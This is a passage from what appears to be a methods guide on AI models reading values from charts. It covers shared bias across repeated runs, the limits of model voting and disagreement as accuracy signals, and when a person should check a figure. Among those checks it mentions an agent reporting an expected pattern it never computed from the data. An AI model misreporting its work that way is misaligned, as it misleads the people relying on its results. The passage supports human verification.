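Suppose Ashby used 42 GWh in some year, and a model tends to read the value as 40, the nearest tick, so its bias is −2 GWh. If the random error is typically 1 GWh, averaging nine independent runs reduces it to about a third of a GWh. The average is still close to 40, and the runs agree closely, because they all share the same bias.

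Asking several models doesn't necessarily solve this. Half of the models in PlotGround gave the same wrong answer for the bar that ended beyond the last tick, so a vote would have chosen it.

Disagreement between a model's runs is more informative than agreement, but it is an imperfect guide to accuracy. Berkane and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.35 between how much a model's runs differed on a chart and how accurate the combined table was. Charts with more disagreement tended to have worse tables, but many charts didn't fit the pattern. It is better to check the reading against something outside the model, such as the printed line, a published total or a person's measurement.

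### When a person must check the figure

Nobody can check every reading in a large project, and a model is of little use if someone has to repeat all its work. A person should look at the original figure in these cases:

- A value decides the conclusion, or a plausible error in it would change the decision.
- Repeated runs disagree, or a reading conflicts with a printed label, a total or the text.
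- The chart is of a type that the acceptance test didn't cover or on which the model failed.
- The image is damaged, or lines overlap where the value lies.
- The finding is surprising, or the agent reports an expected pattern without having computed it from the data.

A random sample of the remaining readings also needs checking, because these rules miss errors that cause no warning. For important values, the person should measure the point before seeing the model's answer, because someone who knows that the model read 40 may accept 40 for a point that lies at 42.
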